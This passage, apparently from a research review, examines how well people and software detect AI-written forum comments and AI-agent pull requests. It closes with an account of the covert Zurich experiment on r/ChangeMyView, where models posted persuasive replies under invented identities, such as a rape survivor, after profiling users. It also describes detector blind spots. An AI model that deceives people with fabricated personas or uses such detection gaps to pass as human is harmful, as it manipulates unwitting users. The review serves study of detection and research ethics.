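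Longer discussions did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy was highest for threads of eight comments and close to chance for threads of sixteen, perhaps because the judges lost concentration. The theorems on collecting more text describe the best possible judge, so they do not account for fatigue.

Bouleimen and colleagues also asked the judges how they had recognised the AI, and analysed the answers of the 58 who were right at least 80% of the time. Of those answers, 82.5% mentioned style, most often a tone without sarcasm or humour. However, most of the 58 may have been lucky rather than expert, because each judge made only about six comparisons. If all 203 judges had the same 61% chance of being right each time, about 50 of them would still get at least five out of six.

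The journal PNAS published a larger test from Georgetown University in November 2026. According to SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026), 1,122 people compared real and AI-generated posts about the 2024 US presidential debate and identified the AI post 58.6% of the time. UA.News' *Study participants recognized AI-generated posts in only 58.6% of cases* reports that the researchers collected 696 posts from X, Truth Social, YouTube and TikTok and had six models write another 1,690.

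Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, objects in the SMC España article that the supposedly human posts may include AI text. The Georgetown researchers could not rule this out. The objection is sound, but it would take a great deal of AI text to change the result. If a tenth of the "human" posts came from an AI, the judges would have had nothing to find in those pairs and would have been right half the time by chance. Their accuracy on the genuine pairs would then be 59.6% instead of 58.6%.

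Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, showed simulated threads to 1,722 people, who caught 40% of the bots, according to Help Net Security's *Bots with good manners are better at fooling people on social media* (2026). This result is harder to use because it has no clear chance level. If participants also mistook 40% of the humans for bots, they were guessing, whereas a rate of 5% would mean they were fairly good at telling the two apart.

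Hostility is a popular but unreliable cue for spotting bots. Surfshark's participants caught 50.2% of the hostile bots and only 38% of the friendly ones, but people in the Georgetown test tended to think negative posts were written by humans. The results may differ because people who search a thread for bots have trolls in mind, while people who compare two posts about a presidential debate expect humans to be angry. A moderator who learned in one setting to treat hostility as a sign of a bot, or of a human, could be wrong in another.

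Professional readers are not clearly better than others at recognising AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on this, includes one in which 63 university lecturers judged excerpts resembling German academic writing. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants, who made 2,318 judgments, could not reliably tell human from AI news texts, although those who reported expertise in the field were more accurate.

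### Software on one-sentence replies

A forum comment is often a single sentence, which gives a detector little text to analyse. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested software on texts of about that length. They started with about 16,000 replies by real users of X, Bluesky and a politics forum on Reddit. Nine models that anyone can download then wrote one-sentence replies to the same messages, each in the style of a particular user. The researchers built a classifier from BERT, a small language model suited to sorting texts into categories. They trained it to tell human and AI replies apart, using equal numbers of each, and then tested it on replies it had not seen.

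The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. When Pagan and colleagues adjusted the models to sound more like the users, accuracy usually dropped by about ten percentage points. A further step typically lowered accuracy by another five to ten points, but it stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. The replies that were hardest to detect also had less in common with what the real users had written.

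A second classifier used features that people can understand, such as word counts and a score for toxic language. Toxicity was among the most useful features on all three platforms. Hashtags and emojis also mattered on X, and the number and length of words mattered on Bluesky and Reddit. After the adjustments, average word length became the most useful feature on all three.

Some of the classifier's success may come from differences in reply length, because the models were instructed to write one sentence while the users had written as much as they liked. Length differences caused by this instruction would not be evidence about AI writing in general.

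Even taken at face value, 85% accuracy is a weak basis for accusing anyone over a single comment. If the classifier misjudges human and AI replies at the same rate, it wrongly flags 15% of human replies, so where AI comments are rare, most flagged comments would come from people.

### Commercial detectors on longer texts

Companies that sell detectors claim far better results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* records advertised accuracies of 99.98% for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero. Independent tests come close to these figures when the texts are long and each is entirely human-written or entirely AI-written.

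*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both detectors on 200 human texts from RAID, a public collection for testing detectors, and on texts from three recent models. Neither detector made a mistake. The test was small, and a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 200. RAID is also available to the companies being tested. The old web pages that Visokay and colleagues used are better evidence of a low false positive rate. Pangram 4 raised only two flags on those pages. An open detector flagged 1,593 of them, and Pangram found no AI writing in any of the 1,593.

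The table compares the short and long texts. The rates for the one-sentence replies again rest on the assumption that errors fall equally on human and AI texts.

| Texts | Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence replies (Pagan and colleagues) | BERT classifier | 85% or more | 15% or less |
| The same, after all adjustments | BERT classifier | about 70–80% | about 20–30% |
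| RAID texts and texts from recent models (*Synthetic Sources?*) | Pangram and GPTZero | 100% | 0% of 200 |
| Web pages from before 2022 (Visokay and colleagues) | Pangram 4 | not applicable | 0.01% |
| The same web pages | Open detector | not applicable | 7.9% |
| Texts in languages other than English (Visokay and colleagues) | Pangram 4 | 71% | not given |
| The same non-English texts | Open detector | 36% | not given |

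Both detectors in the last two rows miss many AI texts in languages other than English. People who write in English as a second language risk being falsely accused of using AI. In the 2023 experiment, every detector wrongly flagged some of the same essays by these writers. Today's best detectors make fewer errors on average, but the average doesn't show whether the remaining errors still fall on the same people.

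Texts written partly by a person and partly by AI are harder to classify. GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as "human" or "AI". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* tested both detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, and they rarely mislabeled these as "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as well and accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. A moderator who wants to catch partly AI-written comments therefore has to accept more false accusations. One study of peer reviews has its conclusion as its title: *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

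Comparing two detectors can expose errors even when the true authorship of the texts is unknown. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labelled AI and GPTZero labelled human. On a yes-or-no question, one detector must be wrong each time they disagree, so at least one made 59 or more errors in 1,000 articles. That detector's accuracy on this sample was at most 94%, well below the advertised figures. Much of the disagreement may concern articles that a journalist and a model wrote together, where the right answer depends on what counts as AI.

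### Why people miss what software finds

Two of these experiments used nearly the same model on the same platform. Readers could pick out Llama 3 70B's Reddit discussions only 56% of the time, while the BERT classifier was right about single Reddit replies from Llama 3.1 70B at least 85% of the time before any adjustments. The prompts and model versions differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

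The percentages understate the gap, because the readers had the easier task. They saw a human text and an AI text together and knew one was AI, while the classifier saw one reply at a time. If the evidence in both kinds of text follows bell curves of equal width, a judge who is right 56% of the time on pairs would be right about 54% of the time on single texts, and a classifier that is right 85% of the time on single texts would be right about 93% of the time on pairs.

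Practice explains part of this difference. The classifier learned from thousands of labelled replies, while a reader in an experiment sees only a handful of examples. Jones and Bergen suggest that future experiments test whether people improve with practice and feedback.

Readers also overlook differences that a program can measure. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, people read real answers from panellists on a British television debate and a GPT model's imitations. The imitations used a more varied vocabulary and avoided words that show how sure a speaker is. The participants did not notice these differences and rated the imitations slightly more authentic than the real answers.

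In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), GPT-4 imitated Reddit users arguing about the 2016 US election. Its comments were indistinguishable from real ones on manual inspection, but the two groups were well separated once software had converted each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning.

A comment can fool most readers and still contain measurable signs that an AI wrote it. These signs may be weak evidence in one comment, but they can add up over an account's history if no human members write the same way.

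### New models, short comments and live forums

The software result is best supported for long texts. In a small check in *Synthetic Sources?*, Pangram and GPTZero recognised every text from recent models. For short comments, the evidence comes from older and mostly small models. Eight of the nine that Pagan and colleagues tested have between 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the ninth has 70 billion. The largest model was no more humanlike than the others, which is evidence against the idea that size alone makes detection fail. But none of the nine is a leading commercial model of 2026, and operators of undisclosed accounts can use those models.

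The tests of human judges have the same weakness. The newest model Jones and Bergen used was GPT-5, from August 2025. Better models could make the judges' task harder, but judges' expectations of AI may also change as they see more of it.

Moving to another platform is a bigger problem for the software. Pagan and colleagues found detectable differences between AI and human text on all three platforms, but the distinguishing features varied by platform. A classifier trained to look for hashtags on X would have little to use on a gardening forum. Their results show that a classifier can be trained for each platform, but they don't show that one trained on X would work on Reddit.

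False positive rates can change too. When Visokay and colleagues moved from standard test texts to real web pages, the rate on English pages rose from 1% to 4.5%. A similar rise on a forum of 20,000 people would mean about 700 more false accusations. Forum comments, with their quotations, jokes and half-sentences, differ from test texts at least as much as web pages do.

People may also be less accurate outside the laboratory, because experiments tell them that an AI is present. Samoa News' *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive was written by AI* describes experiments in which readers who were told nothing about authorship judged AI-written messages as favourably as readers who believed that a person had written them. Asking people who wrote a message can also prompt them to guess. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*,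 participants who read unlabelled AI messages could answer that they were unsure, and about 30% did, while 39% thought that a human had written the message and 31% thought that an AI had. A test that offers only "human" or "AI" as answers counts unsure participants' guesses as right or wrong.

In some ways, real forums give people more evidence than experiments do. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit group devoted mainly to judging images and other media. It notes that earlier experiments usually gave people fixed items to judge in isolation. Members of a forum can look up an account's old comments, ask it a question and tell each other what they noticed. One member who spots a factual error, such as a gardener who knows that blight doesn't behave as a comment describes in a dry summer, may be enough to prompt the others to investigate.

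## Experiments on recognising AI code contributions

A pull request gives a detector more evidence than a forum comment does. Besides the code, it contains prose (a title, a description and commit messages) and traces of working habits, such as which files the author changed, whether the author made one commit or several, and whether the description has headings and bullet points. An agent's habits can come from its model or from instructions built into the product, so the same pattern, called a behavioural fingerprint, may turn up in thousands of unrelated projects.

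### Where the labels come from

A program can learn fingerprints only from pull requests whose authors are known. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced AIDev, the main collection of such pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version, with 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. This version ends on 1 August 2025. A subset of 33,596 pull requests comes from projects with more than 100 GitHub stars and includes the commits, code and reviews.

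Li and colleagues found the pull requests by searching GitHub for traces that agents leave. Devin submits from its own bot account. Codex, Copilot and Cursor prepare changes on branches (separate copies of the code) whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". For Copilot, the researchers also checked the account name. Claude Code works under the developer's account, so they searched for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

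Branch names are the weakest of these traces because a person can choose the same name. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) rates them as more prone to false positives than bot accounts or co-author lines. These search rules use branch names to assign about 70% of the labels in the subset, those for Codex and Cursor. The Cursor labels have some confirmation, since 92.5% of Cursor's pull requests also carry the agent's own identity as committer, according to *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026).

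A larger problem is that the collection leaves out agents that left no trace, including those whose code a developer committed by hand. Some projects also combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can erase a co-author line. AIDev's comparison set of "human" pull requests, sampled from popular projects, excludes only those by recognised agents, so it may contain undisclosed AI work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests from the human set because ordinary bots or AI agents had made them.

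### Telling five agents apart

Ghaleb's fingerprinting study used 33,580 pull requests from the AIDev subset. Ghaleb reduced 53 features to 41 by dropping those that largely duplicated others. The remaining features include the average length of commit messages, the share of messages that run over several lines, and how evenly a change is spread across files. The classifier, XGBoost, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Ghaleb trained it on four fifths of the pull requests and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing.

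| Agent | Pull requests | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Most important feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 99% | 99% | 0.99 | Commit messages of several lines |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 99% | 98% | 0.99 | Length of the description |
| Devin | 4,822 | 93% | 96% | 0.94 | Commit messages of several lines |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 88% | 83% | 0.85 | Bullet points in the description |
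| Claude Code | 458 | 82% | 57% | 0.67 | Number of conditional statements in the code |

Precision is the share of pull requests assigned to an agent that really came from it. F1 combines precision with sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. The overall F1 of 97.2% is a weighted average in which Codex counts for 65%. The macro F1, which counts all five agents equally, is about 89%. The classifier did worst on Claude Code, assigning 137 of that agent's 458 pull requests to Devin. This matters for undisclosed accounts because Claude Code is the only one of the five agents whose pull requests in AIDev had to be found under developers' own names.

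### The fingerprint of OpenAI Codex

The most important feature for recognising Codex was the share of commit messages that run over several lines. An importance score shows that a feature helps to separate the agents, but not whether Codex scores high or low on it. Ghaleb's first interpretation, that Codex writes unusually detailed messages, therefore doesn't follow from the score alone.

In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb found that Codex writes short commit messages, titles and descriptions. Its median commit message is 35 characters long. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen Codex description is shorter than a randomly chosen one by another agent about seven times in eight.

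The lines in which agents name themselves also inflated the share of multi-line messages, because adding a co-author line to a one-line message makes it multi-line. In the original text, the average share was 84% for Devin and 55% for Copilot. After Ghaleb removed the self-identifying lines, the shares fell to 28% and 2%. The feature had therefore partly measured disclosure, which an undisclosed account would not provide.

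Brevity distinguishes Codex in a group of five agents because the other four write more. Ruth's own commit messages may be just as short, so brevity might be useless for telling Codex from Ruth.

### Agents the program has never seen

The first classifier works on a closed set, meaning it must assign every pull request to one of the five agents in its training data. If kestrel44 runs on a sixth agent, the answer will be wrong. Open-set recognition also allows the answer "none of these".

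Ghaleb built AgenTag to identify which AI agent wrote a pull request. The program first removes self-identifying lines, links to the agents' websites, standard templates and the agents' names. It then converts the title, description, commit messages and other features into numbers, which a small neural network maps to a point with 128 coordinates. Training moves points for the same agent closer together and points for different agents further apart. AgenTag averages each agent's points to find that agent's centre. It assigns a new pull request to the agent whose centre is most similar to the new point, or to no agent if even that centre is too dissimilar.

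With all five agents in the training data, AgenTag reached a weighted F1 of 0.957 and a macro F1 of 0.840. XGBoost did about as well on the same cleaned data, at 0.954 and 0.854, so AgenTag's added complexity is worthwhile mainly for handling new agents. The table shows how much removing self-identification lowered the scores of a version that uses only the titles, descriptions and commit messages.

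| Agent | Typical habit | F1 with self-identification | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Short titles, descriptions and commit messages | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GitHub Copilot | A first commit called "Initial plan" (97% of pull requests) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Devin | Long commit messages, often with a standard prefix such as "feat:" | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Cursor | Plain descriptions with few bullet points | 0.83 | 0.74 |
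| Claude Code | Commit messages with a summary line and a bulleted list | 0.72 | 0.45 |

Three of the agents remain easy to recognise. The higher figure for Claude Code is circular, because AIDev's label for that agent comes from the same line that the program reads.

Ghaleb trained AgenTag on four of five agents and tested whether it could recognise pull requests from the fifth as coming from an unseen agent, repeating this for each agent. The average AUROC for separating the unseen agent from the known ones was 0.837, where guessing would give 0.5. Devin was the easiest to flag, at 0.906. Ghaleb considers the results good enough to justify sending a pull request for closer review, but not to establish who wrote it. A human's pull request should also be classed as matching none of the known agents, so this test alone can't show that an agent wrote one.

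AgenTag can also add an agent without retraining the network. It places ten pull requests known to come from the new agent in the space and uses their average position as that agent's centre. When the experiment added a fifth agent this way, macro F1 over all five was 0.674, compared with 0.840 after full training. The method also requires examples of known origin, which are easy to find for a new product with its own bot account but hard to find for one that people use without saying so.

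### Agents against people

To distinguish agents from people, Ghaleb trained a separate version of AgenTag on agents' pull requests and AIDev's 6,618 human pull requests, 6,403 of which had full commit histories available. On equal numbers of human and AI pull requests, its F1 score was 0.89 with all the information and 0.85 with only the title and description.

Some of that success could have come from recognising projects instead of authors, because AIDev drew its human examples from more popular projects. Restricting the agents' examples to equally popular projects lowered the full version's F1 to 0.86. In the strictest test, Ghaleb used only titles and descriptions from projects containing both kinds of pull request, and the program's F1 was 0.81 on projects absent from its training data. This is the most relevant figure for Ruth, whose project would be new to the program.

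If the program errs equally often on pull requests by people and by agents, an F1 of 0.81 on a balanced set means that it detects 81% of those by agents and wrongly flags 19% of those by people. Among 1,000 pull requests, 50 of them by agents, it would correctly flag about 40 and wrongly flag about 180.

### When only the code is available

Most of the evidence for identifying AI agents comes from the prose in a pull request. Using code alone, AgenTag distinguished agents from people with an F1 of 0.65, and adding code to the other information did not help it tell the agents apart. By contrast, studies of human programmers had found that coding style was the best guide to authorship. A detector may therefore have little evidence to use when a developer lets an agent write the code but describes the change personally.

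Programming languages have strict rules, which leave authors fewer choices than prose does. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven text detectors on code, and they performed poorly. Detectors designed for code do well on material like their training data but often fail elsewhere. In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) trained a range of these detectors on solutions to programming exercises in Python, Java and C++. The average macro F1 was 0.63 on further exercises in the same languages, but 0.20 on research code and general-purpose software in those languages. Random guessing on the whole test set would have scored about 0.46. Every detector answered "AI" for certain human-written samples, but each AI sample was correctly identified by at least one detector.

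The detectors in that test were baselines that Orel and colleagues had not tuned for the best results. Entrants in a 2026 competition run by SemEval, a series of contests in language processing, put more effort into the same problem. According to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), they trained their systems on 500,000 samples of exercise code, and the final test added five new languages as well as research and production code. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.993 on material like the training data and 0.845 on the final test. *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) reports that a score of 0.737 was enough for sixth place among 81 teams. Better training clearly helps, but the drop from 0.993 to 0.845 shows that a score on familiar code is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar code.

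*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) compared eight general-purpose language models with three existing detectors at judging whether programs were written by humans or AI. Two of the detectors labelled almost every program as AI-written. GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which model had written the AI code, while Claude Sonnet 5, asked the same direct question, was right only 33% to 71% of the time. The test used only 18 programming problems, with one human solution to each. Djire concludes that detectors stop working as new models appear, but this experiment is weak evidence of that. One of the two failed detectors, GPT-Sniffer, was built to recognise ChatGPT's code and failed even on that, so the kind of program may have mattered more than the age of the model.

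Mixed authorship is also hard to detect. In Orel and colleagues' test, the best detector labelled 58% of samples combining human and AI work as fully AI and only 39% as mixed. Their collection excludes samples shorter than six lines, so even the best scores on it don't show how well a detector would classify a two-line fix like kestrel44's.

### From labelled agents to undisclosed ones

Ghaleb's first study presents its classifier as able to detect undisclosed agent work, but every pull request in the study came from an agent that AIDev had already identified. The study does not test the classifier on agent-written code submitted by people, and lists this as future work. There still seems to be no published test on undisclosed contributions whose true authorship is known.

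The closest experiment to a test on undisclosed AI accounts is a check in *AgenTag* of the pull requests that AIDev labels as human. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use, such as co-author lines naming an agent, in 334 of the 6,618 pull requests (5.0%). A classifier that was not given these signs rated 693 pull requests as more likely AI than human. Of those, 18.8% carried the signs, and the share rose to 39.1% among the 87 rated above 90%. The classifier's ratings therefore reflected, to some extent, actual AI use in pull requests that people had submitted under their own names.

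The classifier also missed most of the 334 marked pull requests. It caught about 130 of them (18.8% of 693), a sensitivity of about 39%. Ghaleb treats the 693 as an upper bound on AI work in the human set, but the true number could be higher because the other 204 marked pull requests are not among them. The 39% is rough, because the classifier's training data had labelled these pull requests as human, which may have taught it to overlook similar ones, and because some of the marks may reflect only minor help from an AI. It is still more relevant to kestrel44 than the F1 of 0.89, because it comes from work submitted through people's accounts.

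Agents' fingerprints also change over time. When Ghaleb trained AgenTag on the earliest 70% of the agents' pull requests and tested it on the rest, macro F1 dropped from 0.805 to 0.749, and the F1 for Claude Code fell to 0.43. The data covered about seven months, ending in July 2025, so they don't show how well the same fingerprints fit the agents of late 2026. Custom instructions or a developer's edits could alter the fingerprints further, but Ghaleb did not measure by how much.

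A project's template can make people's pull requests look like an agent's. Ghaleb read the 40 pull requests labelled human that the classifier rated most likely to be AI. Thirty had a structured description and standard commit prefixes, and 14 of those disclosed AI use. The other 16 may have come from undisclosed agents or from people who filled in a template carefully, an ambiguity Tindle also faces at AutoGPT. Running the classifier on pull requests from before coding agents existed would show how often it wrongly flags such people, as tests on old web pages did for text detectors.

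Maintainers already make these judgments without software. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. The contributors had disclosed AI use in only 14% of them. Most maintainers gave no reason, and the reasons others gave ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". The study relies on the maintainers' judgment of who used AI, so it cannot show how often they were wrong. It also includes only pull requests that a maintainer disliked enough to mark, which would leave out a tidy fix like kestrel44's.

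## The undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum with almost four million members. They posted through a set of accounts and told nobody on the forum until the experiment was over, whereas readers in laboratory experiments know that an AI might have written the text. The researchers have kept their names private and withdrew their paper. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their extended abstract, describes the design, and the forum's moderators gave their side in a public statement on 26 April 2025, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

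### The forum and its deltas

A member of r/ChangeMyView posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge at least one part of the opinion. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster answers with a "delta" (∆). Each delta shows publicly that an argument worked, so the forum attracts people who study persuasion. OpenAI has tested its models on a downloaded copy of the discussions. The rules also forbid undisclosed AI comments and bots.

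### From post to reply

The researchers' software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023 to answer, because the models might lack that knowledge. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three ways of writing a reply, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty.

For a generic reply, the models received only the post. For a personalised reply, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. Both kinds of reply came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that earned deltas.

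The models produced 16 candidate replies to each post. A language model then judged them in a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers told the moderators that they had written none of the comments themselves but had checked every one for harmful content before it was posted.

That check let through many invented identities. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, traces the practice to a prompt in the study's planning documents that barred the models from lying about facts and real events but allowed them to "make up a persona" with past experiences. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers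 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the prompt for the profiling model falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent, so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analysed the comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. It found that 42.9% of them contained a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma. A language model labelled the comments, and the two researchers found no systematic errors in a sample of 100. If the three groups were of similar size, some of these claims must have appeared outside the personalised replies, which would make up only a third of the total. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* suggests instead that the invented identities belonged to the personalised replies.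 The released data do not record which group or model a comment came from.

### Counting the accounts and comments

The published totals differ, mostly because they cover different things. The Decoder gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment. The extended abstract covers 1,061 posts and describes the experiment as still running, so its figures are interim. Jaidka and Ahmed's archive holds 1,532 comments by 33 accounts, and they do not account for the other 251.

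The abstract also reports more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of a news report that quotes the researchers, gives a higher figure of over 20,000 upvotes. Both figures can be right, because upvotes and karma are different measures and the researchers gave the larger number later.

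The researchers created 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A shadow-banned account can still read and post, but nobody else sees what it writes. The other 13 accounts must therefore have earned nearly all of the 137 deltas, or between 10 and 11 each on average. That is consistent with the public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account that Jaidka and Ahmed cite.

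The Washington Post also reports that the 13 accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. This must be their combined output, because 13 accounts each posting ten times a day would have passed the experiment's total of 1,783 comments within two weeks. The forum received about 7,000 posts a day, so the AI share was roughly 0.14% to 0.21%. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged about 70 human comments a day while finding at most 15 from the experiment.

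### Did the comments persuade?

The extended abstract reports persuasion rates three to six times the human baseline, which is the share of people's direct replies that led to a delta.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

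Profiling the posters made almost no measurable difference. The success rates of personalised and generic replies differed by about one percentage point, far less than the uncertainty in either figure. Training on successful comments seems to have made the replies less persuasive. The personalised replies did better than 99% of individual members who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment.

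These rates are based on 478 posts. The researchers excluded the other 583, more than half, because they had since been deleted. They do not say whether they treated the human baseline the same way, which could matter a lot. If the three groups were equal in size, the 478 posts produced about 70 deltas. If the deleted posts produced none, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, which is still above the baseline, but only by a factor of about two and a half.

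Willison raises the more serious problem that the experiment compared people, most of whom presumably stuck to their own experiences, with a program that could invent any experience that suited the argument. A person who was also free to make things up might have done just as well, so the result can't be attributed to AI writing alone. Community members also asked how the researchers knew that the posters awarding the deltas were human. A delta records only what someone wrote that day, and there was no later check on whether the changed view lasted.

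### Unnoticed by members, stopped by filters

According to the extended abstract, members "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments" throughout the experiment. Although weaker than it sounds, this is the best evidence so far that AI comments can pass as human on a live forum.

This is the researchers' own report, and it covers what people said, which may differ from what they thought. The forum's rules may also have discouraged people from voicing doubts. In their statement, the moderators had to reassure members that Rule 3 did not prevent them from discussing the fake accounts named there, which suggests that an accusation in an ordinary thread could break the rule. A member with doubts might have kept quiet or messaged the moderators privately, where the researchers would not have seen it. If there were any such messages, they did not expose the experiment, because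 the moderators learned of it from the researchers.

Members also had few clues that the accounts were run by AI. The 1,532 archived comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so members would rarely have seen the same account twice in one discussion. Even the judges in the Collective Turing Test, who knew to look for an AI, did only modestly better than guessing. A suspicious member could have opened an account's history and compared the identities it claimed. On average, the archive contains about 20 comments with identity claims per account. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed each comment separately, so their results don't show whether any account's claims contradicted each other.

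Reddit's software stopped most of the accounts. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*), but Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said it had not known about the experiment. According to Administrata, the researchers attributed the bans to automated spam filters. Both statements from Reddit can be true if the filters restricted the accounts as spam and nobody looked further.

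These reports do not show what triggered the filters. The cause may have been the accounts' age, how they connected or how often they posted, and a person who behaved the same way might also have been banned. The 21 bans are therefore good evidence that a platform can stop accounts its members would have accepted, but not that it can recognise AI writing. Neither the filters nor the members caught the 13 accounts that survived the first two weeks, which kept posting until the experiment ended.

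Jaidka and Ahmed found that 74.8% of the AI comments appealed to outside sources, such as laws or research, and 64.7% appealed to personal experience. In earlier studies of human arguments on the same forum, most comments made no claim to authority. Disagreement appeared in 93.3% of the AI comments, though the forum's rules require it in direct replies. Jaidka and Ahmed call this pattern a signature of the covert accounts, but they have not yet made the comparison with human comments from the same threads that would show how much of it comes from the topics and the kind of reply.

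On the available evidence, an AI wrote the comments and members were not told, but a researcher approved each comment before it was posted. This was feasible at 10 to 15 comments a day, and the researchers argued that the review kept them from technically breaking the rule against bots. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about autonomous AI, although it is often described as an attack by bots.

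### The dispute over ethics

The moderators objected first that the researchers had not asked their permission. They wrote that they would have refused, because members do not come to the forum to debate with an AI or to be experimented on. They also objected to the profiling and to the invented personas of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. They said the researchers had obtained ethical review for arguments based on values, then switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee. The moderators did not object to research in general, and listed studies that the forum had taken part in. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told The Washington Post that he felt violated but thought the researchers meant well.

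Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said it broke Reddit's user agreement and the norms of academic research.

The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a test with consent could not show what a malicious operator might achieve. They had chosen a forum where people ask to hear opposing arguments. They apologised for breaking the rules but thought the subject important enough to justify it. They also maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a magazine report archived in the AI Incident Database. That claim seems inconsistent with The Decoder's report that one bot argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

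The university's ethics committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. A spokesperson told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter review, including coordination with communities before experiments. But it judged the risks minimal and the findings important, and said that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate.

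Outside reaction was mostly hostile. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, agree that it was unethical but defend experiments on online communities that researchers conduct openly.

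The researchers' best argument is that the study needed an unaware audience, but this does not justify everything they did. The study may have needed unaware members, but the researchers could have told the moderators without spoiling it, and expecting a refusal is a poor reason for not asking permission. They also did not need a fictional rape survivor to test whether AI can persuade people. Leaving out the invented lives would have spared the members the worst of the deception and given the researchers a fairer comparison with human commenters.

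### What became of the study

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025. After more than a month of correspondence, the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Two days later, Lee wrote that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing "formal legal demands" against the university and the research team. That same week, the researchers decided not to publish, and public access to their draft ended. They also gave up any further use of the data, according to Research Live, so other scientists can't check the persuasion rates against the original records.

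Lee did not respond when The Washington Post asked what the legal demands would involve, and the press reports from that spring mention no lawsuit or settlement. He promised Reddit would keep strengthening its detection of inauthentic content. Reddit also announced further measures against AI bots, which 9to5Mac warned could compromise the company's long-standing approach to privacy.

### Other experiments on unwitting users

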